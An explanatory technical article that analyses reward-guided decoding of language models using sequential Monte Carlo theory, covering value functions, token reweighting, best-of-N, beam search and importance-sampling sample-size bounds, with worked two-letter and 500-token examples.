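# The limits of reward-guided decoding, analysed with sequential Monte Carlo theory

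## What is reward-guided decoding, and how does sequential Monte Carlo carry it out?

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model without changing its weights. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and the text so far, and a decoding program draws one token from that distribution. Reward-guided decoding also scores finished or partial texts and uses the scores to decide which continuations to keep.

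The score may come from a model of human preferences, a verifier that checks whether a solution is correct, or a classifier for some property such as tone. It can also reward undesirable outputs, which developers want to find before their users do. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) steer a model towards such outputs in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

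Much of this practice fits inside sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of algorithms that grow, weight and resample a population of candidates. SMC dates from the early 1990s, when it was called particle filtering and was used to track the hidden state of a changing system from noisy measurements. In *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) review more than two decades of work on SMC, including theorems about its accuracy that make it possible to ask how far this kind of steering can go. SMC is now used on language models. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at LinkedIn ran it on frozen models of seven billion parameters and reached 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with Qwen2.5-7B.

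### The target distribution

The base model is the frozen model, and π_ref(y) is the probability it gives to a whole text y. This probability is the product of the next-step probabilities over H steps, where H is the horizon and a step may be a single token or a block of tokens. The notation omits the prompt because it stays the same. The reward r(y) is a number assigned to a finished text y.

An obvious aim would be to make the expected reward as high as possible. The trouble is that the best distribution for that purpose puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a handful of ties. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge for moving away from the base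 model:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over texts drawn from π. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The positive number β sets the price of departure. The distribution that maximises J has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

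where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This π* is the target distribution. The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z, and putting that into J leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π = π*.

The last equation also implies that a decoder with output distribution π falls short of the best achievable J by exactly β·KL(π‖π*), as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. Maximising penalised reward and sampling accurately from π* are therefore the same problem, so sampling theory can be used to analyse reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula back through control theory in the 2000s to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical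 physics. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common fine-tuning method, targets the same π* by changing the model's weights.

Often the reward is just 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026), which uses a teacher model as π_ref, shows that if the base model succeeds with probability p, the target π* multiplies the odds of success, p/(1−p), by exp(1/β). For example, if the base model succeeds 1% of the time and exp(1/β) is 100, the target succeeds about half the time. As β approaches zero, the target's success rate approaches 1 and π* approaches the base model conditioned on success, in which failed texts have probability zero and successful texts keep their relative probabilities.

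Replacing exp(r(y)/β) with a factor that is 1 for success and 0 for failure gives that limit directly. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before. To cover both cases, let φ(y) be any non-negative reward factor that rises with the reward, so that π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·φ(y).

In a toy example, each text has two letters, each a or b, and the base model gives all four texts probability 1/4. The reward factor is 4 for "aa" and 1 for everything else. Then Z = (4+1+1+1)/4 = 1.75, and the target gives "aa" probability 4/7 and each other text 1/7. With β = 1, this corresponds to a reward of log 4, about 1.39, for "aa" and zero otherwise. A decoder that always wrote "aa" would have an expected reward of 1.39 and a KL penalty of 1.39, so its net J would be zero. J is 0.35 for the base model and log 1.75, or about 0.56,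 for the target.

### The value function

The formula for π* applies to whole texts, but the base model writes them one step at a time. Listing every text and computing its target probability is feasible for four texts but not for problems of practical size, because the number of texts grows exponentially with H. A decoder therefore needs a way to judge a prefix, the part of the text written so far.

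The value function V*(s) is the expected reward factor φ when the base model completes the text from a prefix s. When φ is 0 or 1, V*(s) is the probability that the base model's completion succeeds. V* equals φ for a complete text and Z for the empty prefix. For an incomplete text, V*(s) is the average of V*(st) over next steps t drawn from the base model, where st is s extended by t. The SMC literature calls V* the optimal twist.

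Given V*, sampling from the target is easy. At each step, draw t with probability

π*(t | s) = π_ref(t | s)·V*(st) / V*(s).

The recursion guarantees that these probabilities sum to 1. When they are multiplied along a whole text, the V* in each numerator cancels with the V* in the next denominator, leaving π_ref(y)·V*(y)/V*(empty prefix). This equals π_ref(y)·φ(y)/Z, which is π*(y). A single pass from left to right therefore produces an exact sample, without comparing or discarding candidates.

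In the two-letter case, V*(a) is the average of 4 and 1, or 2.5, and V*(b) is 1. The first letter is a with probability 2.5/(2.5+1) = 5/7. After an a, the second letter is a with probability 4/(4+1) = 4/5. The probability of drawing aa is therefore 4/7, which matches the target.

The catch is that V* is an average over every possible continuation, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing it is typically intractable. Decoders work with a value estimate, V̂, instead. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, go through several ways of learning one:

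- Regression lets the base model complete many prefixes and fits V̂ to the reward factors that result.
- Classification trains a model to tell prefixes of target texts from prefixes of base-model texts, which works because V*(s) is proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities.
- Methods from reinforcement learning penalise V̂ wherever it breaks the recursion above.

A process reward model, which rates the intermediate steps of a solution, is also a value estimate when a decoder uses it in this role, even if it was not designed as one. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate value without training a model in one variant of their method, by sampling a few continuations from each prefix and averaging the rewards along them.

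The crudest estimate sets V̂ to a constant 1 for every unfinished text and to φ(y) for a finished one. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also have a variant that needs less compute and counts only the reward earned so far, which is equivalent to this constant score when all the reward arrives at the end. Here is what happens in the two-letter case if a decoder uses this score and samples step by step in proportion to π_ref·V̂.

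| Text | Base model | Reward factor | Target | Step by step with constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/4 | 4 | 4/7 | 2/5 |
| ab | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/10 |
| ba | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| bb | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 |

The decoder chooses the first letter with equal probability, because the score does not favor "a". After an "a", it chooses "a" again with probability 4/5, but if it wrote "b" first, it cannot go back. It therefore produces "aa" with probability 2/5 instead of the correct 4/7.

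### The algorithm

SMC deals with such mistakes by keeping N candidate texts, called particles, at once and selecting among them. It draws each next step from a distribution q(t | s), called the proposal. The simplest proposal is the base model. One round goes as follows.

1. For each particle, the sampler draws a next step t from q(t | s) and appends it to the prefix s.
2. It gives each particle the importance weight w = [π_ref(t | s)/q(t | s)] · [V̂(st)/V̂(s)].
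3. It divides the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1, and draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to the result. Particles with high weights tend to appear several times in the new population, and particles with low weights tend to vanish. This is resampling.

The rounds repeat until the texts are complete. In the last round, V̂(st) is the true reward factor φ, and the sampler draws a single particle with probability proportional to its weight and returns it, instead of resampling the whole population.

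The first ratio in the weight corrects for drawing from the proposal q when the target is built on π_ref, and it equals 1 if q is the base model. Without this correction, words to which q gives higher probability than π_ref does would tend to appear too often in the output. The second ratio measures how much the new step has improved the text's score.

Take four particles in the two-letter case, with the base model as proposal and the exact values V* as the score. Suppose the first letters are a, a, b and b. Each a has weight 2.5/1.75, about 1.43, and each b has weight 1/1.75, about 0.57. The normalised weights are 5/14 for each a and 1/7 for each b, so on average about 2.9 of the four resampled particles begin with a. Suppose three do, and adding the second letters gives "aa", "ab", "aa" and "ba". The new weights are 4/2.5 = 1.6 for each "aa", 0.4 for "ab" and 1 for "ba", so this run returns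 "aa" with probability 3.2/4.6, or about 0.70. This probability varies between runs, and its average approaches 4/7 as the number of particles N grows.

If a different proposal draws the first letter as a with probability 5/7 and b with probability 2/7, the correction is 0.7 for an a and 1.75 for a b. Multiplying these by 1.43 and 0.57 respectively gives a weight of 1 in both cases, up to rounding, because the proposal already makes the adjustment that the weights would otherwise make.

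Resampling is not free, since every copy of one particle displaces another. Many implementations therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven, and they judge this by the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (sum of squared normalised weights)

The effective sample size is a rough count of the particles that still carry meaningful weight. It equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Near that lower end, the sampler suffers from weight degeneracy, meaning that a few particles carry nearly all the weight and the rest use computation for no benefit. A common rule, which Naesseth and colleagues describe, is to resample when the effective sample size falls below N/2 and otherwise to carry the weights forward and multiply them by the next round's. The four particles above had an effective sample size of 3.4 after the first letter, so under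 that rule the sampler would not have resampled them.

If V̂ is wrong, SMC may need more particles, but its target distribution stays the same, provided V̂ never assigns zero to a prefix that could still earn a reward. Consider a particle that never goes through resampling, with the base model as proposal. The product of its weights is φ(y)/V̂(empty prefix), because every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the errors cancel. With resampling they cancel on average, and Zhao and colleagues stress that SMC's estimate of Z is therefore unbiased whatever the intermediate scores. For example, a large population samples almost correctly even with the constant score that misled the step-by-step decoder. About half the particles begin with a, the final weights are 4 for "aa" and 1 for the others, and the last draw returns "aa" with probability very near 4/7.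 Naesseth and colleagues accordingly treat the intermediate distributions as useful only insofar as they help to reach the final one.

### Measuring the error

Total variation distance measures how near a decoder's output distribution is to the target π*. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the distance is at most 0.1, the probability of any event, such as a correct answer or a curse word, is within 0.1 of its probability under the target. In the table above, the step-by-step decoder with the constant score is 3/14, or about 0.21, away from the target, and all of its excess probability is on the two texts that begin with b.

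The weights become more unequal as the target moves further from the base model. The natural measure of this distance is the chi-square divergence, χ²(π*‖π_ref), which is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over texts drawn from π*, minus 1. For N complete texts from the base model, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the approximation ESS ≈ N/(1+χ²). In the two-letter case, χ² is 27/49, or about 0.55, so a hundred texts from the base model are equivalent to about 64 from the target. The KL divergence for the same pair, KL(π*‖π_ref), is 0.23 nats. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-square averages the ratio itself, so chi-square is far more sensitive to rare texts that are much more probable under the target than under the base model.

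Rohatgi and colleagues use worst-case measures instead. Sequence-level coverage is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over whole texts, here (4/7)/(1/4), or 16/7. Step-level coverage, C_act, is the largest such ratio for a single next step, here (4/5)/(1/2), or 8/5. A text's ratio is the product of its step ratios. For "aa", this is 10/7 for the first a times 8/5 for the second, or 16/7.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how closely a decoder can sample from π* with a given number of score queries. A limit on steering, in this sense, is the error that remains for a given number of particles and score queries. An SMC run with N particles and H steps makes about N·H score queries and as many draws from the base model, though the N particles can advance in parallel.

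Using enough particles can make that error as small as desired. Naesseth and colleagues cite a theorem that, with N particles, the KL divergence from SMC's average output to the target is at most C/N for some finite constant C. Whether this is practical depends mostly on C, which can depend on the length of the text, the distance between target and base model, and the quality of V̂. A laptop can run enough particles if C is ten, but if C doubles with every additional token, no data centre can run enough for a long text.

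The error measures only how far the sampler's output distribution is from π*. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a target that fails to capture what people wanted and a sampler that fails to reach the target. Using more particles helps only with the second failure.

The remaining error can be computed exactly for the two-letter case, again using the constant score, with the base model as proposal. All weights are equal after the first letter, so there is no reason to resample, and SMC amounts to drawing N complete texts and choosing one with probability proportional to its reward factor. With one particle, "aa" comes out a quarter of the time, as in the base model, and the total variation distance to the target is 0.32. Two particles raise the probability of "aa" to 0.36 and reduce the distance to 0.21. Four particles bring them to 0.46 and 0.11. The step-by-step decoder, which scores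 both letters at both steps, makes four score queries, the same as SMC with two particles, and is about as accurate. But its error stays at 0.21 unless the score changes, while SMC's error can be reduced further by adding particles.

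## Which decoding methods are forms of SMC, and what does each leave out?

The sampler described above has five settings: the number of particles, the proposal, the intermediate target, the resampling rule and the way it chooses a final text. The intermediate target is the distribution that the prefixes should follow after a given step, which in that sampler is proportional to π_ref(s)·V̂(s). Many decoding methods correspond to particular choices of these settings, though their inventors did not always have SMC in mind.

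Best-of-N draws N complete texts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Token reweighting changes the probabilities of the next token as the model writes. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) does this with a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have some property. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned estimate of the final reward, and *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model trained on finished texts. *Controlled Decoding* also proposes block-wise best-of-N, which repeatedly draws several short continuations and keeps the best.

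Other methods use SMC explicitly. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to constraints such as a maximum word length, sometimes with masking, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. Zhao and colleagues' twisted SMC uses a learned value estimate. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) runs a particle filter on mathematical problems and scores each step with a process reward model.

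| Method | Particles | Proposal | Intermediate target | Resampling | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | Base model | None | None | Highest reward |
| Sequential importance sampling | N | Any, often the base model | None | None | Draw in proportion to weight |
| Token reweighting (FUDGE, controlled decoding, ARGS) | 1 | π_ref·V̂, normalised at each step | π_ref·V̂, without the weights needed to reach it | None | The only text |
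| Block-wise best-of-N | N candidate blocks, 1 kept | Base model | None; V̂ ranks the blocks | Keep the highest V̂ | The only text left |
| Particle filtering with a process reward model | N | Base model | π_ref times the exponential of all scores so far | Every step | All N texts |
| Twisted SMC | N | Base model or π_ref·V̂ | π_ref·V̂, with V̂ trained to approximate V* | Every step, or when the effective sample size is low | Draw in proportion to weight |
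| SMC steering under constraints | N, each extended in several ways | Base model, with or without masking | Base model restricted to prefixes that still obey the constraint | Every step, without replacement | Weighted set of N texts |

The older methods are still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests best-of-N and token reweighting as ways to balance helpfulness against harm, and best-of-N does best among the methods that leave the model frozen. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses best-of-N and ARGS as baselines. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the controlled decoding rule with a newly trained value model, but only at the 20% to 80% of tokens where the base model is least certain.

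### Token reweighting

Token reweighting keeps a single particle and draws the next token from

q(t | s) = π_ref(t | s)·V̂(st) / A(s), where A(s) = Σ_t π_ref(t | s)·V̂(st).

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, so A(s) is the average value estimate one step ahead. Dividing by A(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing V̂ with V* gives the exact rule from the previous section.

Yang and Klein derived the rule from Bayes' theorem. Given that the finished text will be formal, for example, a token's probability is proportional to its base probability times the probability that a text continuing from it will be formal. When the reward factor is 0 or 1, the second probability is V*. They trained the classifier on prefixes, each labelled with the outcome for the whole text. In one test, GPT2-Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that scanned, rhymed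 and ended a sentence. It never succeeded alone, but it succeeded 44% of the time with FUDGE. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic check 45% of the time.

Zhu and Lu identify this procedure as SMC with N = 1. An SMC sampler with q as its proposal would give each particle the weight

w = [π_ref(t | s)/q(t | s)] · [V̂(st)/V̂(s)] = A(s)/V̂(s).

The score of the new prefix cancels, so the weight is known before the next token is drawn. The weight is the average score of the continuations divided by the score of the current prefix. A weight above 1 means that V̂ was too low for the current prefix.

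Token reweighting throws this weight away. To see the effect, let W(y) be the product of the weights along a text y, and let V̂ equal φ for finished texts. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the decoder's probability for y:

π_ref(y)·φ(y) / [V̂(empty prefix)·W(y)].

The numerator is the target before normalisation, so the decoder produces texts with a large W(y) too rarely and texts with a small W(y) too often. In the two-letter case with the constant score, A(a) is 2.5 and A(b) is 1, so W is 2.5 for texts that begin with a and 1 for texts that begin with b. Multiplying the decoder's four probabilities (see the table in the previous section) by W gives 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which are the target's proportions.

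With only one particle, the weight has no effect, because it is always 1 after normalisation. If the decoder instead generates two texts independently and picks one in proportion to W, the total variation distance to the target falls from 3/14 to 3/28.

Dropping the weight does no harm if W(y) is the same for every text. This holds when V̂(s) = A(s) for every unfinished prefix s, so that each score is the average of the scores one step later, as it is for V*. If V̂ also equals φ at the end, working backwards gives V̂ = V* everywhere. Token reweighting is therefore exact only with the exact value function, up to a factor common to all continuations of the same prefix, which normalising removes.

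Masking is a simple case in which the identity fails. Here V̂ is 1 for a prefix that has not yet broken the constraint and 0 for one that has, so A(s) is the total probability that the base model gives to permitted tokens. Lew and colleagues asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. A masked decoder began the word "mortgage" and got stuck at "mortg". If the base model gives the permitted tokens only 2% of the probability at that point, an SMC sampler would multiply the particle's weight by 0.02 and probably drop the particle. A masked decoder leaves out this weight and continues.

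Controlled decoding departs from the identity in another way. Mudgal and colleagues estimate the expected reward of a prefix and exponentiate it when they sample, whereas V* is the expectation of the exponentiated reward. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so their rule undervalues prefixes whose completions vary widely in reward. In the two-letter case with β = 1, the prefix a gets a score of 2 instead of 2.5, and the decoder produces "aa" with probability of about 0.53 instead of 0.57. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that balances reward against KL divergence one token at a time, which they note is more restrictive than balancing them over whole texts.

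A more basic problem with ARGS's scores is that its reward model learns only from comparisons of finished texts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such training leaves the scores of unfinished texts free to take any value. At the extreme, the model scores every unfinished text zero and gives the whole reward at the last token. The decoder then follows the base model until that token, as it does with the constant score in the two-letter case.

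Experiments show the damage. Khanov and colleagues found that putting more weight on the reward raised the average reward up to a point and then lowered it, and they suspect that the decoder was optimising for short-term reward. When Hu and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-1.7B, the average helpfulness score, judged by a separate reward model, dropped from 1.81 to −9.57. A value model trained to score prefixes raised it to 5.53.

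Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes too, assuming that a prefix of a preferred text is better than a prefix of a rejected one. This makes the prefix scores meaningful but does not ensure that they satisfy the averaging identity. They prove that the resulting step rule is proportional to the ratio of two optimal distributions, one over prefixes of the new length and one over prefixes one token shorter. Sampling would be exact only if dropping the last token from the longer prefixes gave the distribution over the shorter ones, which it generally does not.

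### Intermediate targets

Weights can correct the final distribution, but the intermediate target determines which prefixes are kept long enough to be completed. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues call an intermediate target prefix-only if it leaves out future rewards, as in the variant of their method that uses less compute. A lookahead target is π_ref·V*, so it matches the distribution of prefixes of texts drawn from π*.

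They class the method of Lew and colleagues as prefix-only. A prefix-only target does not penalise "mortg", because it has broken no rule yet. A lookahead target multiplies the prefix's weight by the probability that the base model will finish the text legally, which is close to zero. Both targets lead to the same final distribution, but the prefix-only sampler wastes particles on "mortg" because their weights don't drop until the next token breaks a rule.

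The particle filter of Puri and colleagues also builds its target from prefix scores. At each step it resamples prefixes in proportion to the exponential of their current score, without dividing by the exponential of the previous one. The intermediate scores therefore accumulate along the text, whereas they cancel in the sampler of the previous section. Suppose two solutions have the same base probability and the same final score, but one scored 0.9 at each of two earlier steps and the other scored 0.2 at both. The implied target makes the first about four times as probable as the second, because its earlier scores total 1.4 more and exp(1.4) is about 4. This target is reasonable if every step of a solution should be sound, but it differs from π* if only the final answer matters.

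Even when V* is known exactly, resampling by its square root can work better. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) drew whole reasoning steps from the base model, because the ideal proposal is intractable for steps of many tokens. For a reward factor of 0 or 1, they work backwards from the last step, choosing each intermediate target to minimise the variance of the next weight, and arrive at π_ref·√V*. If two prefixes are equally probable under the base model and succeed 1% and 81% of the time, resampling by V* favours the better one by 81 to 1, while resampling by √V* favours it by 9 to 1. The smaller ratio keeps more particles on the weaker prefix, whose rare successes would otherwise be represented by very few texts.

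Markovic-Voronov and colleagues instead judge intermediate targets by how closely the intermediate weights predict the final weights, and prove that lookahead targets are optimal by that measure. Their algorithm nevertheless resamples with the prefix-only target, which takes less compute. It uses lookahead only for low-reward particles that resampling has duplicated, rewriting their last blocks and then accepting or rejecting the changes.

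### Sampling and maximising

Several methods in the table select the highest-scoring candidate instead of drawing one at random, and that step is not SMC. For example, given N texts from the base model, sequential importance sampling draws one with probability proportional to φ(y), so its output distribution approaches π* as N grows. Best-of-N instead picks the highest-scoring of the N texts, so as N grows it approaches the highest-scoring text the base model can write.

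In the two-letter case, best-of-N returns "aa" whenever at least one of the N texts is "aa", which happens with probability 1 − (3/4)^N. For N = 3 this is 0.578, almost exactly the target's 0.571. For N = 16 it is 0.99, and the total variation distance from the target has grown to 0.42. Adding samples moves best-of-N further from the target but brings SMC closer to it.

Mudgal and colleagues cite a result that best-of-N still comes close to sampling from the optimal KL-penalised distribution, but the β in that distribution depends on N. In the example, N = 3 corresponds to β of about 1 and N = 16 to β of about 0.24. An SMC user sets the strength of the steering with β and its accuracy with N, whereas in best-of-N, N sets the strength and there is no separate control for accuracy.

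The same distinction applies to weighted majority voting. To answer a mathematical problem, this method adds up a verifier's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Feng and colleagues show that the totals are importance-sampling estimates, so as N grows, each answer's share of the total score approaches its probability under a target with the verifier's score as the reward factor. Only the final choice is a maximisation, and it is over answers rather than individual texts.

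Block-wise best-of-N takes a maximum over the candidates for each block. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it becomes ordinary best-of-N when one block covers the whole text. With blocks of 16 tokens, choosing among 4 candidates at a time gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete texts of 256 tokens. But the repeated choices can take the output much further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model by log N − (N−1)/N nats, and multiply this by the number of blocks for the block-wise version. The bound is 1.8 nats for the 16 complete texts and 10.2 for 16 blocks with 4 candidates each. These are upper bounds, so the true gap may be smaller, but part of the higher reward may come from stronger steering.

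Beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes at each step, so it looks like SMC with the randomness removed. In an example from Lew and colleagues, beam search with a large beam and the prompt "The Fed says" returned the single word "no". The base model, LLaMA-7B, gives this completion a probability of about 1 in 125,000. Long completions are far more probable as a group, but there are so many that each one is less probable than "no". A wider beam finds completions like "no" more reliably, so extra computation can make the output worse.

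Puri and colleagues argue that maximising is also riskier when the score is unreliable, because the text with the highest score may rank first because of a scoring error. On competition mathematics, their particle filter matched a parallel form of beam search using between a sixteenth and a quarter as many samples. The comparison does not isolate the effect of random selection, since the beam search also differs in splitting its budget among independent search trees.

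Hard pruning causes an error that extra particles cannot remove. FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, and Khanov and colleagues mostly used 10 in ARGS. A text that needs any other token has probability zero under the proposal, so reweighting cannot recover it. The greedy version of ARGS keeps only the top-scoring token. Lew and colleagues show that a sampler can avoid duplicates without pruning in this way. Their algorithm extends each particle in several ways, always keeps the heaviest candidates, and fills the remaining places at random from the lighter ones. It requires a similar amount of computation to beam search, but every candidate with a positive weight has some chance of surviving, and the estimate of Z stays unbiased.

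## How many complete samples are needed when the target is far from the base model?

The simplest way to sample from the target π* is importance sampling with no guidance during generation. The decoder draws N complete texts from the base model and returns one with probability proportional to its reward factor φ. The number of texts it needs depends on how far the target is from the base model.

A decoder that chooses among N complete samples from the base model can return a text y only if y is one of them, which happens with probability at most N·π_ref(y). The same bound holds for any set of texts. Suppose the target gives a set of texts probability 0.5 and the base model gives it one in a million. A decoder with 1,000 samples then returns a text from that set at most 0.1% of the time, so its total variation distance from the target is at least 0.499. These limits hold for every rule for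 choosing among the N texts, including best-of-N.

This limit no longer applies once N reaches the sequence-level coverage C, the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y). Rejection sampling draws one text at a time and accepts it with probability π*(y)/(C·π_ref(y)). It accepts one draw in C on average, and an accepted text is an exact sample from the target. In practice C is unknown, and Zhu and Lu point out that the user has to guess it. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the sampler wastes computation in proportion to the overestimate. Coverage is also a pessimistic estimate of how many samples are needed, because a single text can determine it even if the target almost never produces that text.

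### The sample size theorem

Let ρ(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y), and let D = KL(π*‖π_ref), the average of log ρ over texts from the target. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that log ρ is close to D for most texts drawn from the target.

For sufficiency, let N = exp(D + t) with t ≥ 0, and let Y be a text from the target. For any function f of a text, the importance-sampling estimate of f's average under the target has an expected absolute error of at most

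√(E[f(Y)²]) · ( exp(−t/4) + 2·√P(log ρ(Y) > D + t/2) ).

The first term in the brackets shrinks as t grows. The second shrinks once t is much larger than s, the typical size of log ρ's fluctuations around D.

To see why roughly exp(D) samples are necessary, suppose the decoder draws only N = exp(D − t). The average of ρ over texts from the base model is 1, so the base model produces a text with ρ above exp(D − t/2) with probability at most exp(−(D − t/2)). The chance that N draws include even one such text is therefore at most exp(−t/2). If t is large compared with s, nearly all texts from the target have ρ above this threshold, and the decoder has almost certainly seen none of them. All of its normalised weight, which still adds up to 1, is then on texts that the target rarely produces.

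The required number of samples, N, thus lies roughly between exp(D − ks) and exp(D + ks), where k is one or a few. Chatterjee and Diaconis call this a cut-off on the logarithmic scale. In many large systems, D grows in proportion to the system's size while s grows with its square root, so log N becomes predictable to within a few per cent even though N remains uncertain by a large factor.

### A text of 500 tokens

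Suppose the base model writes "a" with probability 0.5 at every step and "b" otherwise, and the target writes "a" with probability 0.6, independently, for 500 tokens. This is the target for a reward of 0.405β per "a", because exp(0.405) is 1.5, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. The KL divergence per token is

0.6·log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201 nats.

For the whole text D is about 10.1, and exp(D) is roughly 24,000.

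The standard deviation of log ρ is 4.4 here, so moving one standard deviation either way changes the number by a factor of about 85. The range runs from 280 to two million, and accurate sampling needs at least the upper end. Just over half of the target's texts contain 300 or more "a"s, while the base model writes such a text about once in 220,000 attempts. By the counting argument, 24,000 draws include one at most 11% of the time, which leaves a total variation distance of at least 0.41. The same calculation for texts with 312 or more "a"s shows that two million draws still leave a distance of at least 0.11. At 24,000 draws, importance sampling is only beginning to work. (Resampling during generation changes these counts.)

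The chi-square divergence gives a much larger number. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* reviews a result that the bias of the estimate is at most 4(1+χ²)/N for any function with values between −1 and 1. For a decoder that returns one text, the total variation distance is therefore at most 2(1+χ²)/N. In the example, 1+χ² is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04 for one token and 1.04^500, or about 3×10^8, for the whole text. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 this way takes between six and seven billion draws. The number actually needed is between two million and that figure.

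The two measures differ because a few enormous values of ρ can dominate the chi-square divergence. In the example, these values come from texts with around 346 "a"s, and fewer than one in 50,000 of the target's texts has that many. A decoder could miss all of these texts with almost no effect on its output. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) makes a related point about mean squared error, which equals χ²/N for the simplest test function, the constant 1. Mean squared error can be infinite even when the method gives small errors with overwhelming probability, so the paper treats a small value as sufficient for success but too strict as a requirement. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* proves that a sample size near 1+χ² is necessary as problems get harder, but only if the variance of ρ under the target stays below the square of its average. The 500-token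 example violates that condition by a wide margin.

### When the theorem's condition fails

The KL number can also be far too small. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, restated in terms of texts, the base model chooses evenly among a million texts, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. The log ratio, log ρ, is then about 13.1 for the special text and −0.7 for all the others. Its average under the target is 6.2, so exp(D) is only about 500, but a run of 500 draws from the base model has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the special text. The condition fails because log ρ is never near its average.

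| Target | exp(KL) | 1+χ² | Sequence-level coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, "a" raised from 0.5 to 0.6 | 24,000 | 3×10^8 | 4×10^39 |
| Half the probability on one of a million equally likely texts | 500 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Base model conditioned on a success rate of 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For any target, exp(KL) ≤ 1+χ² ≤ coverage. In the last row, all three are equal. In the first row, coverage is extremely large because of the text consisting only of "a"s, which neither model will ever generate. In the second row, 1+χ² and coverage are better guides than exp(KL) to how many samples are needed.

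The usual checks also fail in the case with the special text. A run that misses the text produces N equal weights and so an effective sample size of N, the best possible value, even though half of the target is absent from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a more general result about a common convergence test, which estimates the variance from the same sample. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the test will very probably have passed, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest instead requiring the heaviest sample's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs, to be below a threshold such as 0.01. In an example close to the one above, with 100 tokens and a target probability of 0.7, this measure detected samples that were too small but that the variance test accepted. They acknowledge that it would still fail for the special text.

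### Rare events

The theorem leaves open what happens between its lower and upper limits. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) settles this question for estimates of an event's probability. Over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate divided by the true probability approaches 1 if and only if ρ(Y)/N approaches zero in probability. Here Y is now drawn from the target conditioned on the event, and ρ compares that conditional distribution with the proposal.

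If each sample is weighted by its ratio ρ, the weights of N samples should add up to about N. A single text with ρ above N would outweigh that expected total, so if the target often produces such texts, the sample either misses them or depends on a few lucky draws. In the 500-token example, about half of the target's texts have a ratio above 24,000, and about 5% have a ratio above 35 million. Golowich and colleagues use the same kind of tail probability to measure errors in the value estimate, instead of the chi-square divergence, which rare but extreme errors can make enormous.

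Beh and colleagues also show that slightly more than exp(D) samples can be too few. If the fluctuations of log ρ have no upper limit relative to their typical size, as with a normal distribution, N must exceed exp(D) by a factor whose logarithm is much larger than s.

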